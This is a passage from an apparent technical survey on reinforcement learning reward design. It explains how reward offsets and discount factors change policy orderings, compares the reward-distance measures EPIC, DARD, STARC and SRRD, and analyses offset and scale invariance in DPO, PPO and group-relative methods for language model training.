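If runs can end at different times, the same offset can change the policy ordering. A run of T steps gains c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹), so a positive offset adds more to longer runs. The robot in the earlier example can reach a charger worth 10 by a direct route of two moves or a detour of four. At γ = 0.9, the direct route returns 9 and the detour returns 7.29. Adding 2 to every reward raises these returns to 12.8 and about 14.17, so the detour becomes better than the direct route. Never reaching the charger returns 20, which is better than either.

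A negative offset has the opposite effect, and removing one can eliminate the incentive to complete the task. Naik and colleagues describe a grid in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The average reward is −1, so centering would make every reward 0 and every policy optimal.

Designers sometimes use this effect deliberately. Schulman and colleagues trained a simulated biped with a reward for forward speed, penalties for effort and impact, and an extra 0.2 per time step, and the run ended if the robot fell. Without the extra reward, they explain, the robot might have learned to end the run as quickly as possible to avoid the penalties.

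To add an offset c to each step's reward without changing the ordering, a designer has to compensate for the steps that would have followed if the run had not ended. Keeping the terminal potential at zero does this by adding c/(1 − γ) to the final step instead of c. In the charger example, the final step gains 20, and both routes gain exactly 20 in total. In language model training, the reward model usually scores each response once, so adding the same number to every response to a prompt doesn't favor longer ones.

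Whether a fall ends the run or sends the robot back to the start also affects which policies are best. Wan and colleagues trained policies on both versions of five robot tasks and tested every policy on the endless version. In most cases, the policies trained on the endless version earned more reward per step and fell more often. On the Humanoid task, for example, TD3 trained on the endless version averaged a reward of 7.92 per step, with about 112 resets in 10,000 steps. Trained on the version that ends, it averaged 5.67 with fewer than one reset. A fall subtracts 10 from the reward in the endless version, while in the other version the robot loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards.

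### Training with a shorter horizon than intended

Developers often train with a lower discount factor than the one they care about. This can change the policy ordering, and the effect can be large in endless tasks. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) points out that Q-learning and the related algorithm Sarsa do not maximise average reward, and that the policies they find depend on the discount factor.

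A moderate change in the discount factor may still leave the best policy unchanged. In the choice between a reward of 1 now and 2 after three steps, any discount factor above 0.794 favours the later reward. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) cites a classic result by David Blackwell that generalises this point. Every finite environment has a threshold discount factor above which optimal planning also maximises average reward. Shortening the horizon while staying above the threshold therefore still yields a policy that maximises average reward, although it may reorder worse policies.

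Lowering the discount factor can also make value estimates more reliable. Amit and colleagues prove an exact equivalence for one-step TD learning. Let γₑ be the intended discount factor and γ a lower one. Training a critic at γ gives the same parameters as training it at γₑ with rewards multiplied by γₑ/γ, a learning rate multiplied by γ/γₑ, and an added penalty of

(γₑ − γ)/(2γ) × V(s)²

The penalty pulls the estimates towards zero, so a few lucky samples cannot raise an estimate as much. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the penalty's weight is 0.05. It applies to a state each time that state appears in the data, so rarely visited states receive little penalty.

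Amit and colleagues tested the effect on 1,000 random four-by-four grids, judging the value estimates at a discount factor of 0.99. When data were scarce, training at a lower discount factor gave clearly more accurate estimates. The lower factor helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the process moved slowly between parts of the grid. They cite earlier work by Jiang and colleagues that suggests a similar benefit for an agent that plans with a model estimated from limited data.

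They then trained TD3 on simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience and 20 seeds per setting, and scored the final policies by undiscounted return. Discount factors of around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, and lower ones were generally better with fewer. These discount factors therefore produced better policies by the intended standard, even though they made the training objective differ from it.

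Penalizing the size of the critic's weights gave similar gains in the grids, with the discount factor left at 0.99. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from steadier estimates and does not require a different ordering. On the robots, the weight penalty sometimes helped less than a lower discount factor and sometimes more.

Wan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the average reward in 53 of their 60 combinations, even though maximising reward over a longer horizon is closer to maximising average reward. There were large exceptions, such as the Swimmer task, where three of the four algorithms did much better at 0.999. Reward centering reduced the harm from the longer horizon but did not remove it, so the large offset in the values explains only part of that harm.

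Very low discount factors often work badly, possibly for reasons other than a changed ordering. The usual explanation is that the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, becomes too small for the learner to detect. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) argues from experiments that the main problem is how much the gaps differ in size between states.

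Suppose a robot is walking towards a goal worth 1 and can wait for one step at any point. If it is n steps from collecting the reward, the difference in value between walking and waiting is γⁿ(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5, this gap is 0.5 when n is 0 and about 0.0000005 when n is 20. Multiplying the reward by a million would make the second gap detectable, but the first would then be 500,000, and a network would have to represent both accurately. If the learner stores the logarithm of each value instead, the gap is log(1/γ) at every distance, or about 0.69 here. van Seijen and colleagues map value estimates to a logarithmic space for this reason. They prove that the method converges under standard assumptions, and in their experiments it made lower discount factors usable.

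## Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A reward that a network has learned from data almost never orders policies exactly as the intended reward does, so developers need to know how large the difference is. Comparing the rewards' raw values gives misleading answers. Suppose a robot moves between two squares, A and B, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, and the intended reward is 1 for moving from A to B and 0 for everything else. Consider two alternatives to this reward. The first, the negated reward, flips every sign, so it orders policies in reverse. The second, the disguised reward, adds shaping with a potential of 0 at A and −2 at B, then doubles the result, which leaves the order of policies unchanged.

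| Move | Intended | Negated | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | −1 | −1.6 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B to B | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The negated reward is 2 away from the intended one by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), and the disguised reward is 4.8 away, so the opposite reward looks closer than the equivalent one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this error has no limit, because a reward can be arbitrarily far from a multiple of itself, and a reward and its negation come arbitrarily close as both shrink towards zero. They also object to testing a learned reward on held-out data, because a policy that trains on the reward soon behaves in ways the data doesn't cover.

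Training a policy on each reward and comparing the results can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who ranks three destinations X, Y, Z, and a learned reward that ranks them X, Z, Y. The trained agent goes to X under either reward, but if X later becomes unreachable, the learned reward leads the agent to Z, the user's least favourite.

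Developers need a *pseudometric*, a distance that may be zero between two different rewards. Like an ordinary distance, it is zero between a reward and itself, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third reward is never shorter than the direct distance. The triangle inequality lets developers use a stand-in when the true reward takes a lot of time or money to query. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, any learned reward within 0.1 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true reward.

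### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' pseudometric is called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for all shaped copies of that reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. If m(s) is the average reward for going from s to a random state, and m̄ is the average of m over random states, the formula becomes

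C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

The canonical form is therefore the original reward, shaped with m as the potential and shifted by a constant. Shaping a reward with a potential Φ lowers m(s) by Φ(s), apart from a constant. Subtracting m(s) puts Φ(s) back, adding γm(s′) removes γΦ(s′), and the last term cancels the leftover constants.

With uniform distributions over the two squares, the intended reward has m(A) = 0.5, m(B) = 0 and m̄ = 0.25, so the move from A to B has a canonical reward of 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.225 = 0.275. The disguised reward has m(A) = −0.8, m(B) = 2.2 and m̄ = 0.7, so the same move has a canonical reward of −1.6 + 1.98 + 0.8 − 0.63 = 0.55.

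| Move | Intended, canonical | Disguised, canonical |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | −0.275 | −0.55 |
| A to B | 0.275 | 0.55 |
| B to A | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| B to B | −0.225 | −0.45 |

The shaping has gone, and only the factor of 2 remains. EPIC removes this with the Pearson distance

√( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so ρ is 1 here and the distance is 0. The negated reward has a correlation of −1 with the intended one and a distance of 1, the largest possible. Uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. Without the canonical form, the intended and disguised rewards would have a correlation of −0.65 and a distance of 0.91.

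### Which transitions count

The user also chooses a *coverage distribution*, which determines which transitions EPIC uses to compute the correlation and how much weight each one gets. If neither this distribution nor the one used to compute the averages includes a particular state, the rewards in that state do not affect the distance.

EPIC does not use the environment's transition probabilities, so it can account for moves that are impossible during training. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because such moves may become possible after deployment. They compare two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy. If the robot sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff incurs a penalty of 1 to avoid a square with a penalty of 4. A developer who trained only in the grid without slipping would see no difference between the rewards,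 but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on *regret*, which here means the return lost, as judged by one reward, by following the policy that is optimal for another. (Earlier, regret meant the return lost during learning.) If rewards 1 and 2 have an EPIC distance of d, the regret under reward 1 is at most

16K × ‖R₁‖ × d / (1 − γ)

where ‖R₁‖ measures the size of reward 1. K is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes. A uniform distribution keeps K at or below the number of possible transitions, which is 144 for six states and four actions. At γ = 0.9, the bound could then be about 23,000 times the distance times the size of the reward, so it is informative only for very small distances. A broad distribution guards against missing a transition that matters, but including transitions that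 never occur makes the bound looser.

### Learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts how well policies perform after training. In their simulated maze, an agent steers a point around a wall to a goal. They fitted one reward to labels taken from the true reward and another to comparisons of trajectories. They inferred two more from expert demonstrations with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy alongside the reward. They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the distance a poor predictor. Mirage matches the true reward except near a remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

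The coverage distribution came from a random policy, an expert policy or a mixture of the two. The table shows average returns under the true reward over nine training runs, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
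| Fitted to labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Except for Mirage, rewards close to the true one produced good policies and distant ones produced poor policies, even after the wall was moved. Mirage looked nearly perfect under the random and expert distributions because those policies almost never reach the remote spot. The mixture reveals the difference because it gets past the wall and then wanders.

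The distances are less useful for choosing among the three closest rewards. With the wall moved, training on the true reward gave the worst policies of the three and training on the reward fitted to comparisons gave the best, the reverse of their order by distance. This may be noise, since there were only nine runs each. But the distances predicted the results well mostly where they differed by a lot, so the experiment provides little evidence about rewards that are nearly equivalent.

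### Errors in both directions

EPIC removes shaping and scaling but not S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for particular outcomes while keeping the average for each action the same. EPIC can therefore assign a large distance to equivalent rewards. Skalse and colleagues give a counterexample, which we can describe as a robot that can press a button or wait in either of two states, A and B. One reward gives 1 if pressing the button in A leaves the robot in A, and 0.1 if it moves the robot to B. The other reward swaps these two values. Both give 0 for everything else.

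Pressing the button in A has a positive expected reward under both functions, whatever the transition probabilities, and nothing else earns any reward. A policy's expected return is therefore a positive constant times its expected discounted number of presses in A. The constant may differ between the two rewards, but both always order policies the same way. Yet with uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, the correlation between the canonical rewards is only 0.025, so the EPIC distance is 0.70, about the same as for two uncorrelated rewards.

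The example shows that two particular rewards can rank policies the same way under all transition probabilities even though they differ by more than shaping and scaling. This is consistent with the converse of the shaping theorem, which concerns a single bonus that must be safe for every reward.

EPIC can also assign a small distance to two rewards with opposite optimal policies. Suppose a robot can push a box or leave it alone, and a push succeeds half the time. One reward function gives 100.01 for a successful push and −99.99 for a failed one, for an average of 0.01. The other gives 99.99 and −100.01, for an average of −0.01. Both give 0 for leaving the box alone, so the optimal policy is to push under the first function and to leave the box alone under the second. But the functions differ by only 0.02 for each push outcome, so their correlation is almost 1 and their EPIC distance is almost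 0.

Skalse and colleagues use this construction to prove that EPIC cannot bound regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. This result is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' bound because that bound grows with the size of the reward, and the rewards in the box example are far larger than the returns at stake.

### DARD and realistic transitions

EPIC's averages include jumps between any two states, even if no single step could connect them. A network that has learned its reward from real trajectories has never seen such jumps, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. In 2022 Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, to reduce this problem. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give its canonical form as

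C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

Here S′ is a state that a random action can lead to from s, and S″ is a state that a random action can lead to from s′. DARD then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does. All the transitions in the formula are possible except perhaps the one in the last term, from S′ to S″, because S″ is a successor of s′ and may not be a successor of S′. Both states are at least close to s and s′.

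Skalse and colleagues show that this last term can still cause errors. In their example, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards are 0 on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. All policies tie under both rewards, so the policy orderings match, but the DARD distance is positive. They add that DARD has no proven regret bound, and that converting a reward to its canonical form might change its policy ordering.

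### STARC

Skalse and colleagues' own measures, called STARC metrics (for Standardised Reward Comparison), also remove S′-redistribution. They have three steps.

**Canonicalise.** A linear function c maps two rewards to the same result exactly when they differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. One such function is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γVπ(S′) − Vπ(s) ]

where S′ follows the environment's own transition probabilities and Vπ is the value function of any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random. The name for this version is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. The expression is the advantage of action a in state s under π. It ignores shaping because advantages do not depend on it, and it ignores redistribution because it averages over next states.

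**Normalise.** The canonical reward is divided by its size:

s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R))

where n is a norm, such as the root of the summed squares. If c(R) is 0 everywhere, which means that all policies tie, it stays at 0.

**Measure.** The STARC distance is the distance between the results:

d(R₁, R₂) = m( s(R₁), s(R₂) )

where m can be Euclidean distance or any other measure that agrees with a norm up to constant factors.

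Suppose pressing the button in A leaves the robot there with probability 0.8. The average reward for pressing is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 under one reward function and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 under the other. For any fixed policy, every advantage under the first is about 2.9 times the corresponding advantage under the second. Normalising removes this factor, so the STARC distance is 0.

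STARC therefore ignores exactly the three changes in the policy-ordering theorem, so its distance is zero if and only if the two rewards order policies the same way. This holds for the transition probabilities and discount factor used in the calculation, so a developer who plans to deploy a reward in a different environment should calculate the distance with that environment's transition probabilities.

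### Bounding regret from both sides

Let J₁ and J₂ be expected return under rewards R₁ and R₂. Suppose a developer replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because π₂ does at least as well under R₂. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss under R₁ satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁. The constant U depends on the environment and the choice of STARC metric, but not on the rewards.

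Suppose the norm sets the gap between the best and worst policies to 1, and the standardised rewards differ by at most 0.01 on any transition. At γ = 0.9, any policy's expected returns under the two standardised rewards then differ by at most 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. Replacing π₁ with a policy π₂ that does at least as well under R₂ therefore lowers the standardised expected return under R₁ by at most 0.2, or a fifth of the gap, because the returns can differ by 0.1 for each policy. The policies need not be optimal, so the bound also covers a training run that stops early, as long as the run has not lowered expected return under R₂.

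There is a matching lower bound. For any two rewards, some replacement that R₂ permits loses at least

L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where L is another positive constant that does not depend on the rewards. The proof uses the picture of policies as points on a map, with expected return as a tilted plane above it. Up to constant factors, a STARC distance is the angle between the directions in which the two planes rise most steeply. Moving along a contour line of J₂ leaves J₂ unchanged, but it changes J₁ unless the contours are parallel. The set of policies always contains a ball of some fixed size, so there is room to move a certain distance along the contour, and the loss grows with the angle.

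A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. EPIC has neither bound. The box example shows that it lacks the upper bound, and the button rewards show that it lacks the lower one, since they are far apart under EPIC but have no regret. Any two pseudometrics that satisfy both bounds agree up to constant factors, but those factors may be large, so the theorem doesn't determine which STARC metric works best in practice.

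### Tests of STARC

Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards and calculated how closely each of 223 measures correlated with regret. The measures combined different canonical forms, norms and distances.

With Euclidean norms throughout, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL. Replacing the Euclidean norm with the sum of absolute values raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. VAL did better than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and distance, and eight of the ten best measures used VAL.

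The choice of norm mattered for EPIC's canonical form. One combination, based on the largest single entry, reduced its correlation with regret from 0.778 to 0.052. Regret in this experiment compares only optimal policies, so the correlations show how well each measure captures differences in which policies are optimal, but they don't test how training on those rewards would go.

The other experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target. Its states are continuous, so the distance has to be estimated from samples. With Euclidean norms, STARC distances range from 0 to 2.

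| Compared with the original reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| Second, less valuable target added | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negated reward | 1.71 |

The order is as expected, but the estimate for the shaped copy is too high, since its true distance is 0. Skalse and colleagues think this happens because the calculation sums absolute values, so all noise adds to the distance. A sampled STARC distance can help rank candidate rewards in a large environment, but at this level of error it could not confirm that two rewards are equivalent.

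### When the data contain few transitions

Missing transitions cause a different problem for EPIC. A ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 distinct moves. EPIC's sample estimate adds up the rewards it has but divides by the number it would have with complete data. This distorts the averages, so some shaping remains.

Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate how missing transitions affect EPIC, using eight states and a reward of 1 plus random shaping. The canonical reward should not depend on the shaping. Over 1,000 random potentials, the standard deviation of EPIC's estimate of the canonical reward for one transition was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing.

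Their alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, or SRRD. It also ends with the Pearson distance, but its canonical form has more terms:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) ]

S₁ stands for states that follow s′, and S₂ for non-terminal states that follow s. S₃ stands for all states in which a sampled transition begins, and S₄ for the states that follow those. S₅ and S₆ stand for the states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first three terms in the bracket resemble EPIC's, but they use next states that the data are likely to contain. Alone, these terms would not cancel the potentials of S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄, because the groups differ. The other four terms cancel those potentials.

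The last two terms can still pair states that no sampled transition connects. Nyanhongo and colleagues bound the resulting error, assuming that the data include nearly all the realistic transitions in the formula. Let M be the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, both in absolute value. The leftover shaping, as a fraction of the largest possible canonical reward, is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These are upper limits, so SRRD may not be the most accurate in every case.

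An experiment with 200 trials per setting compared samples of a reward with samples of a shaped copy in two 20-by-20 environments. The correct distance between the two rewards is 0, and SRRD came close to it with less data than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the data covered under 10 per cent of the conceivable transitions, and EPIC was barely better than a plain correlation of the raw rewards.

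They also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of trajectories, by matching the agent's reward to the most similar labelled rewards. Across 28 combinations of domain and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. In the strategy game StarCraft II, with the game's own scores as the reward, SRRD's accuracy was 76.5 per cent, compared with 67.4 for EPIC and 69.5 for DARD.

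Nyanhongo and colleagues did not test STARC in these experiments. They argue that estimating a value function can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which direct comparison is meant to avoid. SRRD needs less computation in this respect, but it does not remove S′-redistribution, so in stochastic environments it can still assign a nonzero distance to rewards that order policies the same way.

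### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

All these distances need a second reward to compare with. A designer who is writing a reward from scratch usually has no such reference, but may be able to ask an expert which behaviours are better. Muslimani and colleagues therefore propose the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, which compares a reward's ranking of trajectories, or of lotteries over trajectories, with a person's ranking. It uses a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

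(P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y) )

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1.

In the driving example, the reward ranks a policy that crashes one time in ten above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. For someone who disagrees with the reward on this pair but agrees on the other five, the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

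The coefficient depends on which items are ranked. At the fork with the slippery ramp, the 10-point and 20-point rewards rank the three trajectories in the same order, so their coefficient is 1. Adding an even gamble between the ditch and the large charger lowers it to 0.67, because only one of the rewards ranks the gamble above the small charger. Two rewards can therefore have a coefficient of 1 on a finite list and still order policies differently.

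Muslimani and colleagues prove that positive scaling never changes the coefficient, and that shaping doesn't either if the items in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. They then tested the coefficient's usefulness with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid in which an agent has to find food and water and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose between two rewards. The ranking was presented as an expert's, but it came from the task's own score, the number of steps without hunger.

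Muslimani and colleagues counted a choice as successful if the chosen reward led to better training results than the other, judged by final return and by the area under the learning curve. They averaged these results over three algorithms, 18 settings per algorithm and ten seeds. Participants had a success rate of 0.65 when they saw only the reward functions, 0.93 when they also saw the coefficient, and 0.95 when they saw the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. Both improvements were statistically significant. Participants also reported a lower mental workload, although this did not include the effort of producing the expert's ranking.

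The area under the learning curve depends on learning speed, so the coefficient helped people choose rewards that trained well in this task. But the rewards in a pair could differ in what they favoured as well as in their scale. The study therefore shows that better-aligned rewards tended to train better, but not whether the coefficient could help someone choose between equally aligned rewards.

### What a zero distance leaves out

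EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD cannot help with that choice, because they all ignore shaping and scale. They take into account two rewards, a discount factor and some information about transitions, but not the learning algorithm, its settings, the critic's first estimates or the starting policy. For example, Wan and colleagues added an offset of 100 to the reward in their endless robot tasks. This harmed training in almost every case, but the exact EPIC and STARC distances between the original and offset rewards are 0.

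Comparing the two rewards with other rewards does not help. If the distance between R and R′ is 0, the triangle inequality gives

d(R, X) ≤ d(R, R′) + d(R′, X) = d(R′, X)

for any third reward X, and the same holds with R and R′ exchanged. Both are therefore exactly as far from X. Any prediction of learning speed that uses only these distances must be the same for R and R′, even if one trains easily and the other hardly trains at all.

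This limitation is deliberate, because Gleave and colleagues wanted a measure that failures of the training algorithm could not affect. In their maze experiment, the policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, close to those obtained with the true reward, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues infer that the finished rewards were reasonable along the routes the original policies took and misleading elsewhere. If so, the result of training on such a reward depends on the initial policy, which a single distance cannot reflect.

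None of these works proposes a measure of both agreement and learnability. Nyanhongo and colleagues come closest, suggesting that reward distances could help designers find easier substitutes for a sparse reward. A designer could use a distance to confirm that a candidate induces nearly the same preferences as the sparse reward, but would need another test to find which candidate is easiest to learn from.

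Most open problems about reward distances concern stricter or looser kinds of agreement, neither of which involves a learner. A stricter distance would be zero only when two rewards rank policies the same way under all transition probabilities. The button example shows that such rewards can differ by more than shaping and scaling, and there is still no complete description of the permitted changes. A looser distance would require only that the rewards have the same optimal policies, but the known conditions for this are too complicated to turn easily into a distance.

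A measure of learnability would need the algorithm, the starting policy and the training budget as inputs. The most direct method is to train on each reward and compare the learning curves, as Muslimani and colleagues did to score their participants' choices. That took 540 training runs for each reward, even on a four-by-four grid. The effective horizon would take less computation, but it has the same value for a reward and its exactly shaped copies. Reward variance depends on the current policy, which makes it a more promising candidate for language models.

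## Offset and scale: what each training algorithm ignores

Reward distances such as EPIC and STARC treat a reward and its shaped or rescaled copy as the same. Many training algorithms do not, and both changes arise easily when developers train language models. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt. One reward model may therefore score answers to a poetry prompt around 12 and answers to a coding prompt around −3, while another model that fits the data equally well centres both on 0. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

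r₂(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + f(x)

This offset is potential-based shaping with γ = 1. The potential is −f(x) for the prompt and for every unfinished response to it, so the shaping term is zero at every token except the last, where it is f(x). The two rewards are therefore ordering-equivalent. They may rank responses to different prompts differently, but Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that comparison data contain no information about such pairs.

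### Why the optimum ignores offsets

The offset cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, and it also has no effect on the best policy under a KL penalty. Written out in full, that policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the sum of π_ref × exp(r/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward:

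r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective (average reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref) gives, for each prompt,

β log Z(x) − β × KL( π ‖ π* )

Only the second term depends on the policy π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. Adding f(x) to every score multiplies each exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the probabilities in π* don't change.

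Rafailov and colleagues used this rearrangement to train a policy without a separate reward model. When two responses to one prompt are compared, β log Z(x) cancels, so the policy's own probabilities can take the place of the reward. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises the average of

−log σ( β log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

where y_w is the response that annotators preferred and y_l is the other one. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) acts as a reward, and each set of equivalent rewards contains one reward of this form. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often and β is 1. Scores of 1 and 0 then correspond to 0.38 and −0.62, and so do scores of 11 and 10.

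### One PPO update with two equivalent rewards

PPO has the same optimum under both rewards but can take a different path to it. Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word answer, and the policy gives the right word and the wrong word with equal probability. The low reward gives them 1 and 0, and the high reward gives them 11 and 10. The critic predicts 0.5, which is correct for the low reward. The policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the right word, so the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the right word and −0.5 for the wrong one. Multiplying this gradient by the advantage gives each sample's contribution to the policy gradient.

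| Sampled word | Advantage, low reward | Push, low reward | Advantage, high reward | Push, high reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10.5 | 5.25 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0.25 | 9.5 | −4.75 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.25 |

Averaged over all the policy's responses, the push is the same under both rewards. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives the standard reason: the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own responses is the gradient of their total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the average push. But the push can differ within a single batch. If a batch contains three right words and five wrong ones, its average push is still 0.25 under the low reward, but under the high reward it is (3 × 5.25 − 5 × 4.75)/8 =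 −1, which makes the wrong word more likely. Clipping limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct the direction.

The difference disappears once the critic predicts 10.5. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO is not invariant to offsets *given the same initial critic*. Raising the critic's initial predictions by the offset would restore the equivalence, much as changing the starting values does in Q-learning.

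In longer responses, an offset can also bias the average update. The score arrives at the last token, and with γ = 1, PPO's advantage estimate multiplies it by λ for each token it is passed back. If the critic has not learned the offset, the offset adds λⁿf(x) to the advantage of a token with n tokens after it. Suppose f(x) is 5, λ is 0.95 and the policy is about to either end its answer or write 20 more tokens. The offset adds 5 to the advantage of ending, but only 0.95²⁰ × 5, or about 1.8, to the advantage of continuing. A positive offset therefore favours short answers until the critic adapts, and a negative one favours long answers. At λ = 1, the offset adds 5 to both advantages and contributes only noise.

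An offset f(x) that differs between prompts is harder to learn than a shared constant, because the critic has to predict it from each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues note that a learned value function can be hard to optimise. Some earlier developers instead subtracted the score of a human-written response to the same prompt, which removes f(x) directly.

### From pairs to groups

Wu and colleagues proposed an algorithm, P3O, that samples two responses to each prompt and weights the update by r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The offset cancels in every pair, and the algorithm has no critic. They tested it in 2023 on summarising Reddit posts and answering user queries, with policies of up to 6 billion parameters. On the queries, P3O and DPO both had an average reward of −0.30, but the KL divergence from the starting model was 9.8 for P3O and 12.0 for DPO. PPO had an average reward of −0.61 at a KL divergence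 of 7.0. GPT-4 chose P3O's answers over PPO's 57 per cent of the time.

Wu and colleagues never trained PPO on two equivalent rewards, so these results do not measure the harm from offsets. P3O also differs from PPO in other ways, such as treating the whole response as a single action. Comparing responses to the same prompt has since become common. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) takes each response's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other responses in its group, which for two responses gives exactly P3O's difference. GRPO subtracts the group mean, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as the de facto standard for training language models to reason.

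### Tripling the reward

Multiplying a reward by 3 leaves the policy ordering unchanged, but it alters the balance with the KL penalty:

3 × average reward − β × KL = 3 × ( average reward − (β/3) × KL )

Tripling the reward has the same effect on the optimum as cutting β to a third. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and β is 1, tripling a score gap of 1 raises the better response's optimal probability from 0.731 to 0.953.

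Tripling can even change which response the optimal policy gives more often. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the optimum in terms of log-odds:

optimal log-odds = reference log-odds + (score gap) / β

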